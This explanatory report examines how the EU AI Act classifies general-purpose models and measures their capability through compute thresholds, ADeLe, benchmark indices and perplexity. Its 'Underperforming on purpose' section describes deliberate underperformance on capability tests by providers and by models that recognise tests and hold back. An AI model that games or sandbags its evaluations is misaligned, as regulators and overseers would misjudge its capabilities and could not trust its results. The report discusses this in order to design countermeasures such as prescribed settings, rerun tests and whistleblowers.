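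To meet the Commission's rule, a model must generate language, or images or video from text, as well as exceed the compute threshold. The Commission says that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the rule, because it produces none of these outputs.

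The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In the official count, the provider includes only the compute that directly updates the small model's parameters, not the compute used to train the larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain many of the larger model's abilities while its official compute stays low.

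### Why the transcription model does not count

A model can meet both parts of the rule, the compute threshold and the ability to generate language, without being general-purpose. In the Commission's example, a developer trains a model specifically to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The model also generates language, because a transcript is text. But if transcribing is all it can do competently, it does not perform the wide range of distinct tasks that Article 3(63) requires.

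The rule is only a shortcut for applying the legal definition, so the definition prevails when they disagree, whether or not the model meets the rule. For example, an exceptionally broad model that does not meet the rule still counts as general-purpose.

By the same reasoning, the Commission's guidelines exclude models that only turn text into speech, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of pictures, even at 10^24 FLOP. They also exclude a model that makes songs from written prompts, although the Commission treats sung lyrics as speech. Another example is a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but that speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission considers it too poor to make the model general, which fits the word "competently" in the definition.

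The guidelines are less helpful for models between these extremes. Suppose the developer of the transcription model adds translation, then meeting summaries, then answers to questions about what people said. At some point the model becomes general-purpose, but the guidelines don't specify when. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly notes that "significant generality" remains undefined.

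### How the threshold moved from 10^22

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion training tokens at that threshold and about 17 trillion at 10^23 FLOP. Freshfields notes that the higher threshold brings fewer models under the presumption than companies had expected.

The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the models on which it had based the draft used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It decided that these models did not represent those the Act should cover and removed them from the examples. The Commission thus raised the threshold tenfold because it changed its mind about which models were typical, not because it found new evidence about how much compute makes a model general.

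The legal status of the threshold also changed, as the law firm Orrick shows in its comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The draft created a rebuttable presumption that a model above the threshold was general-purpose. The final guidelines call the threshold an "indicative criterion", which sounds weaker, but a provider whose model exceeds it will still want evidence if it claims an exception.

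The draft also covered models that generate text or images, while the final version added speech and video and limited the image condition to models that generate images from text. In the draft, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on code might fall outside the presumption, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines count code as text and don't discuss such a model. Dropping the example may be wise, since a model that can write any program can do many kinds of task.

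The threshold was still 10^23 FLOP as of July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown.

### Measuring generality with tests

Burden and colleagues propose measuring what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. They wrote their framework as external experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the Commission has not adopted it.

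They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. It places general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones below those. Earlier researchers had adapted the theory into a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues chose four of these as the minimum for a general-purpose model:

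- *Attention and search* is finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- *Comprehension and compositional expression* is understanding meaning and expressing ideas.
- *Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction* is generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- *Quantitative and logical reasoning* is working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

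They left out abilities such as moving in physical space because many demanding mental tasks do not need them. They accept that a different selection would be defensible. Some psychologists also think the underlying theory oversimplifies human thinking, and a structure found in people may not carry over to software.

Before scoring, the examiner excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This would probably exclude the transcription model, since its user can only give it a recording. The examiner then tests each remaining model in the medium where it works best, without human help and with the same tools as the others.

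The tests use ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by Zhou and colleagues. ADeLe contains more than 16,000 questions from existing tests, each rated for how much of each ability it demands. For example, a long puzzle full of irrelevant details might demand a lot of attention but very little arithmetic. A language model assigns the ratings using detailed written criteria, and human reviewers have checked its work.

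To find a model's level in quantitative reasoning, for instance, the examiner works through these steps:

1. Discard the questions that demand more of some other ability, because the model might fail them for the wrong reason.
2. Group the remaining questions by how much quantitative reasoning they demand.
3. Calculate the model's success rate in each group.
4. Find the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its score.

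Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its score is 4.

This is more informative than average accuracy, which depends on how hard the questions are and how easily a model can guess the answers. Accuracy also stops distinguishing between strong models as they approach 100%, whereas an examiner can add harder questions to ADeLe without changing its scale. The ratings also help predict results. Burden and colleagues report that a program trained on a model's past answers can estimate which new questions it will get right. Given one question that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, the program typically gives the model a higher chance of success on the first at least 85% of the time.

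### Scaling the scores to human performance

A score of 4 means little unless we know how hard level 4 is. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest defining each level by the share of people who can answer its questions, which would be about one in 10 at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Scores for different abilities would then be comparable.

Human data is easy to collect at the lower levels, where a few dozen answers per question may be enough. At level 5, an examiner would need around 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. Burden and colleagues propose estimating the upper levels from a curve fitted to the easier questions, or giving the hardest questions to experts. A model could also look more or less competent depending on which people the examiner recruits, because graduates will find a science question easier than the general public will.

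### Combining the scores into one

The four scores still have to be converted into a yes or a no. One method is to average them and compare the result with a threshold. Another is to set a threshold for each ability and count how many the model passes.

The choice of average matters when a model has one serious weakness. Imagine a model that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5:

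| Method | Calculation | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) ÷ 4 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.47 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.1) | 0.29 | No |
| At least three passes | 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 pass | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| All four must pass | 0.1 fails | 3 of 4 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets the three strong scores make up for the weak one. The harmonic mean hardly does, because it depends on the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and the reciprocal of 0.1 is 10, far more than the other three reciprocals combined. If the weak score rises to 0.3, the three averages become 0.68, 0.62 and 0.56, and the model passes under all three.

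Choosing an average also means choosing between the definitions of generality. The arithmetic mean measures overall capability regardless of how it is distributed, while the harmonic mean gives much more weight to an even spread.

### How much the average and the threshold matter

Burden and colleagues tried these methods on 15 language models from three families, using scores on ADeLe's own scale. The choice of average made little difference. GPT-4o, for example, had an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84. The largest gap between the arithmetic and harmonic means was 0.14, for both OpenAI's o1 and the old Babbage-002. Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

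The threshold mattered much more:

| Threshold | Models that pass, with any of the three averages |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 of 15 |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 |

Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a threshold, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, giving GPT-4o as the example. Yet GPT-4o scores at most 3.90 in their own table, so including it would require a slightly lower threshold. The four models that pass at 4.0 are o1, o1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

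The 4.0 is also unsuitable for the human scale, where level 4 would mean questions that one person in 10,000 can answer. That standard is much stricter than "competently" implies. Burden and colleagues mention a score of 50% as a possible threshold for the scaled results but have not tested it.

Counting how many abilities reached a threshold gave more sensitive classifications than averaging the abilities. When every ability had to reach the threshold, the number of general-purpose models fell quickly as the threshold rose, and requiring slightly more or fewer passes reclassified several models. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three of the four abilities, or a similar proportion, because even the best models have an occasional weakness.

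The finding about averages probably depends on the sample. All 15 systems were language models with fairly balanced abilities, and different kinds of average always give similar results when the scores are similar. The sample had no music generator, image model or protein-design model, for which an uneven profile could decide the class. The worked example with one score of 0.1 may be a better guide to those systems than the 15 language models are.

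### Where the measures disagree

The three approaches can classify the same model differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a "relatively high" level of generality, G.3, because it can advise, translate and find information. In the tests by Burden and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo averages 2.30, well below every threshold in the table. It can do many kinds of task, but none at a high level of difficulty, so the test scores measure capability at least as much as breadth. A regulator who set a high threshold would exclude models that are broad but weak.

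The tests also support the Commission's admission that compute is an imperfect proxy. The distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 4.13, while Meta's LLaMA-3.1, with 405 billion, scored 3.73. The smaller model had learned from a larger one that reasons step by step, and the 10^23 FLOP rule does not count the compute used to train that larger model.

Compute still has practical advantages. A provider can estimate it before training ends, whereas ADeLe needs a finished model and, for the human scale, a large group of volunteers. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office called existing tests "too immature" to classify models, but the final guidelines allow for using them in future.

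Providers may need such tests sooner than that. A company that trains a transcription model with 10^24 FLOP has to show that the model can do little besides transcribe, and it cannot do so by citing the amount of compute it used.

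## How should a system with no single domain be classified?

A provider can classify a job-application screener by finding its use in the EU's Annex III, but this method fails for a frontier assistant. People may use the same model to write a children's story, draft a contract, fix a program and rank job applicants, and only the last use is listed there. Each use also raises different concerns, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The story may be unsuitable for children, the contract may contain invented facts or expose a client's secrets, the code may have security holes, and the ranking may discriminate.

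A regulator could classify the assistant by its riskiest possible use, which would make nearly every general system high-risk. It could also wait until someone applies the assistant to a particular purpose and classify it by that purpose, or classify the model itself regardless of use. The EU combines elements of all three approaches.

### The two tracks of the AI Act

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the risk levels for systems. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

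On the system track, a system's class depends on its intended purpose. On the model track, every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, and providers of the most capable models have more because of systemic risk. These duties do not depend on what any particular customer does with the model. A frontier assistant is subject to both tracks, because the model track covers its underlying model and the system track covers the finished product.

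The model duties have applied since August 2025, while the high-risk rules for Annex III uses start only in December 2027. Until then, the maker of a frontier assistant must meet the model duties, the bans and the transparency rules, but nobody has to meet the high-risk rules for the assistant or for a recruiting tool built on it.

Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions such as AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products. If a different company builds a recruiting tool on that model, a national authority normally supervises the tool. If the authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI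 Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

### When the assistant itself is high-risk

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems covers general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the whole system high-risk. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as they do for any frontier assistant.

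Under the draft, a disclaimer alone does not keep an assistant from being classified as high-risk. Suppose a provider's terms of service forbid hiring decisions, but its sales page shows a recruiter asking the assistant for the five best candidates. The assistant would still be high-risk, because the provider promotes the use that its terms exclude. To avoid this classification, the provider must describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, from the technical documentation to the advertising.

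Some in the industry object that this would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, since a user can apply one to anything. Abel Dantas reports this objection in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and replies that, under paragraph 12, a system's classification depends on how its provider presents and limits it, and that capability alone does not make it high-risk. This is the better reading of the text. But companies commonly sell assistants as help with almost any task, so these assistants would be high-risk by default unless each provider excluded high-risk uses in writing.

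It is less clear whether excluding high-risk uses in writing is enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class. Every item the Commission lists in paragraph 12 is a document, and nothing there expressly requires the assistant to refuse when a user asks it to rank applicants. Dantas reads the paragraph as requiring genuine limits, and notes that current models will do the high-risk task if asked. If authorities look only at documents, a provider could leave the high-risk class without changing the product.

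The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a rival reading, in which the user decides what a general-purpose system is for, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The Act's definition of intended purpose counts against this reading, because it refers to the use that the *provider* intends. Article 75 also requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system breaks the rules, if customers can use that system directly for a high-risk purpose. This provision is easier to explain if such a system can itself be high-risk.

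Paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with the rule that foreseeable misuse is outside a system's intended purpose. The two are consistent only if a use the provider never ruled out does not count as misuse. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether such a use is misuse.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Even if the assistant's provider does rule out high-risk uses, a customer may still use the assistant for one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant and writes a program that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully designed prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't altered the assistant, but it has changed what the assistant is for, which under Article 25 makes the company the provider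 of a high-risk system.

Article 25 applies in this way only to a system that was not already high-risk. The way the assistant's maker presented it therefore affects who has the provider's duties:

| Situation | Who has the provider's duties for hiring? |
|---|---|
| The maker sells the assistant for any task and sets no limits | The maker, under paragraph 12 |
| The maker's terms exclude hiring, but its advertising shows it | The maker, under paragraph 12 |
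| All the maker's materials exclude hiring, and a company builds a CV-ranking tool | The company, under Article 25 |
| All the maker's materials exclude hiring, and recruiters use the assistant to summarise CVs but rank candidates themselves | Unclear |

The company in the third row now has to show that its ranking tool meets the high-risk requirements, although it did not train the model and may know little about it. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists the help the original provider must give the company, including adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

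But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk class and release its maker from helping customers who ignore the exclusion. A separate paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exemption, requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the help they will give. CERRE considers it unclear whether that paragraph still applies to a supplier that has banned conversion into a high-risk system.

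The last row of the table may be the most common case, and it can arise without anyone deciding to deploy a high-risk system. CERRE describes a company that gives every employee a general assistant. The human resources staff rank candidates by hand but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of skills and experience. Similarly, university teachers may use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work themselves.

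CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies that sell or use such tools would benefit from a high threshold. The warning still seems reasonable, because a university that lets its teachers draft exams with an assistant could not realistically carry out a conformity assessment of it. But under a high threshold, an employer could replicate a ranking tool by having staff ask for comparisons one at a time, and rejected applicants would lose the protections that come with a purpose-built screener. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

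### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues think that regulators should generally focus on how people use AI and on the consequences, not on its technical design. They begin with older, task-specific systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants. These tools differ technically, but they all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. A legislature can therefore write one set of rules for all of them, as Colorado did in 2024.

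The uses of a general-purpose model have no common function. A duty to explain a decision to the person it affects makes sense when a model screens job applicants, but not when it writes a bedtime story. A single rule for all the uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the compute used to train it. Regulators like these features as proxies for risk because they are easy to define and measure, but they correspond poorly to the harms. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting rules cover many uses but have little substance.

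Proxies can also cover the wrong systems. Wang and colleagues note that a compute threshold might include a harmless climate model and miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation. Companies may redesign their products to avoid a technical rule. For example, the EU's rules on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks.

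Some of these criticisms fit the EU's model track better than others. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model would not cover the climate model, which generates no language, images or video. The seed example fits better, because a developer can use distillation to keep a capable model's official compute low. The criticism of shallowness also has some merit. A rejected job applicant will not learn from a summary of a model's training data whether the ranking was fair, but rules for hiring systems can at least address that question.

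### The case for regulating the model

Rules about uses depend on someone declaring a use, but some harms arise without a declared use, and these can occur during training. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there in 2023 over the collection and processing of personal data to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI changed the system by adding disclosures, but the personal data may have remained in the model, which a rule about the system's use would not cover.

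A developer may also use a powerful model internally before offering any product. CERRE explains that the Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. EU legislators therefore seem to accept that the most capable models need oversight even when they have no customers.

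Other harms fall outside every declared use. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will not register as the provider of a high-risk system, and no company will declare that purpose for its product. The authorities could punish the person afterwards, but many people might already be dead. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a prominent advocate of acting earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, citing Bengio's 2023 written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

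The developer is often the only party able to act in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A publisher or recruitment agency that builds on such a model has no reason to run those tests and usually cannot retrain the model.

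The EU has already accepted a version of this argument for one kind of harm. Its Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers systems with other purposes if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse. A company that only licenses a finished model can do little about either, so although the ban formally applies to systems, some of the work it calls for has to be done on the model itself.

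One argument against regulating models is that developers cannot foresee everything people do with general tools. Wang and colleagues observe that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. The comparison is limited because developers can train a model, unlike a telephone, to refuse requests about bombs. Even so, Wang and colleagues write that developers keep control of the systems they release and should not be exempt from responsibility for downstream harm.

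Their stronger reply is that a harm can usually be stopped at other points besides the model. To make a biological weapon, a person needs an idea, the genetic data for a pathogen, materials, a laboratory, and time to culture and test the result. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers without regulating any AI model. This weakens the claim that only the developer can prevent such harms, at least in biology. The reply is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and the model.

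A model-based rule also depends on knowing what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A regulator that classifies models by capability could therefore misclassify a dangerous one.

### Can the harm be traced to a use?

The two sides partly agree. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, and only if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They suggest that biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems could justify such rules, and they give filters against non-consensual sexual images as another candidate. Defenders of model rules, in turn, can accept that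 a hiring tool should meet hiring rules.

Supporters and critics of the model track disagree about whether the most serious harms can be traced to a use. When an employer's ranking tool discriminates, an inspector can identify the purpose, the company that chose it and the applicants who lost out. The employer is also well placed to prevent the harm, for example by checking the rankings or not using them. Someone who expects most serious harm from AI to look like this has good reason to see the model track as a distraction. But if the worst harms will come from anonymous misuse or from a model that its developer cannot control, even a carefully written list of uses does little to prevent them.

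The second of the three conditions makes this disagreement hard to settle. Wang and colleagues want evidence that a harm is plausible before a technical rule applies. But they also say that catastrophic harms often have little or no historical record, so estimating their probability precisely is nearly impossible. A regulator who insists on past cases will almost never regulate the model for such harms, while one who accepts test results and expert judgement may do so often. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

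The EU's two tracks let it regulate without settling this, which seems sensible while the evidence is so incomplete. They also give duties to different parties for different reasons. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses this division of duties partly through the principles of control and foreseeability. The company that builds a CV-ranking tool can foresee its harm better than the model's developer can. When someone asks a model for help with a weapon, the developer has the most control and may be the only lawful business able to foresee the harm.

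AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make even ordinary harms harder to trace. Suppose a manager asks an agent with access to the company's files to plan the staffing of a new office, and the agent compares employees' performance and recommends whom to promote. Promotion decisions are on the Annex III list, but nobody deployed the agent to make them. CERRE argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because it depends on someone having changed the purpose. Under paragraph 12, the agent's maker would have the duties if it had sold the agent for any kind of work. If the maker had consistently ruled out employment decisions, it is unclear who would have the duties.

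## How is capability measured?

To apply the EU AI Act's extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, regulators need a way to measure capability, and training compute is only a rough guide. Researchers and laboratories have tried comparing models with people, combining test scores into a single number, and measuring how well a model predicts text.

### Comparing AI systems with skilled adults

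The best-known human scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, rate a system by how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. They rate narrow and general systems separately:

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
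| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 0 is for software that is not AI, such as a calculator. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 examples.

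A system's level should be read together with its column, narrow or general. AlphaFold is at level 5 in the narrow column and ChatGPT is at level 1 in the general column, although ChatGPT can do far more things. The level also depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For a rare skill, the people in the group are already highly skilled, so a system rated only "Competent" at designing bridges would have to match the median person who can design them.

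A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging overall. That rating is now out of date, since frontier models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

Today's models are harder to place because Morris and colleagues deliberately did not propose a test. They leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. Their definition requires "most" tasks, but they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A model that matched the top tenth of skilled adults on 60% of tasks would be Expert only if "most" means a simple majority.

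"Levels of AGI" rates what a system can do, which may be more than its users get out of it. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it draws better than most people, but says it may only have been Competent in practice because most users found it hard to write good prompts. Whether the people in the comparison may use tools is an open question. For example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety equipment makes little sense when judging whether the car is safe enough.

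### From four test scores to one number

AI developers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, show how a regulator could merge several benchmark scores into one. The proposal, like the framework by Burden and colleagues, is an external study for the Joint Research Centre and not Commission policy. Their worked example uses four benchmarks:

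- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of the five levels in a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming problems.

They ran these on 33 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They call this combination the first principal component and interpret it as general capability. The calculation has three steps:

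1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score of the 33 models and divide by the spread of their scores (the standard deviation). This puts all four benchmarks on the same scale.
2. Find the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
3. Multiply a model's standardised scores by those weights and add them up.

Because the averages and spreads are fixed, the whole calculation reduces to one line, with each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

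Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × T + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, T its result on MATH-level-5 and H its result on HumanEval.

A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores about zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest raw weight but is not necessarily the most informative benchmark. Its weight is large because the models' scores on it were bunched closely together, so a difference of one percentage point is larger relative to the spread of scores. After standardising, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

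Here is the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters:

| | GPT-4o: result | GPT-4o: weighted | Llama 3.1: result | Llama 3.1: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
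| **Score** | | **0.98** | | **0.51** |

Hobbhahn and colleagues give 0.993 and 0.523, because they used unrounded weights. The two models score almost the same on MMLU-Pro, and more than half of the gap between them comes from the science questions.

The last step is to compare the score with that of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example, and eight of the other 32 models scored higher. The researchers leave the choice of reference model to the authorities because it depends on law and policy as well as statistics.

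The ranking of models did not depend much on any one benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When they removed one benchmark, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.91 to 0.93, and with only two benchmarks left it was 0.80 to 0.88. This shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct, because a model whose answers went missing on every benchmark would rank low in each version.

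### How DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, scored −2.66 and ranked 31st, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranked fifth. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in these tests it constantly reached the token limit before submitting anything. It got 7% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing would get about 25% because each question has four options.

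R1 was probably not the only model scored too low. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, solved 80% of the programming problems but got less than 3% on each of the other three benchmarks. Another score looks too high. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. This might be because Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates. They describe the table as a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

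A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that the examiner failed to bring it out, which researchers call poor elicitation. For a regulator, mistaking poor elicitation for a lack of ability is more dangerous than the reverse. The cost-saving procedure proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues would make that mistake easier to make. They suggest starting with MMLU-Pro and skipping the expensive tests if a model scores below, say, 65%. R1 scored 49.9%, so evaluators following this procedure would not have tested it further.

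High scores can also be misleading, because anyone can download these benchmarks and the questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping some test questions secret.

### Underperforming on purpose

Companies normally want high scores because they use them to advertise, but some may want lower ones once a high score brings legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider whether a provider could lower its score by training the model to do worse on the benchmarks or by testing an unaltered model badly. R1's result shows how easy the second would be, since a provider could set a low token limit and claim it was a mistake.

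Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe how to run each test, forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblowers. If the regulator used the provider's stated methods and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to worry about their reputation, because a low score suggests a poor product.

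Reputation seems the weakest of these checks. A company can advertise with other benchmarks, and a model it uses only internally has no customers. Rerunning the tests is a stronger check, but the regulator needs enough access and skill to do it. The prescribed settings also need to be complete. The proposal's list covers step-by-step reasoning, the randomness of the answers and the number of runs, but it omits the token limit, the setting that ruined R1's result.

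All these measures target providers. They would do less about a model that recognises a test and holds back without the provider's instruction. This is a growing concern because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The four benchmarks are now outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that the best models had little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, and they recommended reviewing the whole set every six months. But if the benchmarks are replaced, a formula fitted to the old set cannot score models on the new one. The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, so it cannot distinguish a model that answers every question correctly from a far more capable one.

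The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids both problems by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks together with the capability of the models. It uses a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who had sat different exams. Every model gets one capability number, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The method then assumes that

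expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ADeLe similarly defines a model's level as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If the benchmark's difficulty is 160 and its slope is 0.1, a model at 170 should score about 73% and a model at 150 about 27%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

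Models can be compared on the same scale without all being tested on the same benchmarks. An early chatbot and a frontier model of 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, but models released between them have been tested on both old and new ones, which links the two. Epoch can therefore add harder benchmarks as the best models approach full marks on the old ones. The method still needs some benchmarks on which the best models fall short of full marks, because a model with full marks on every benchmark has scores that give only a lower bound on its capability.

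In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Within a week, it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. The scale has no natural unit, so a gap between scores is easiest to understand as time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that pace, the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra represents between three and four months of progress.

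### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that requires no exam questions. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

For each token in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, then

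loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

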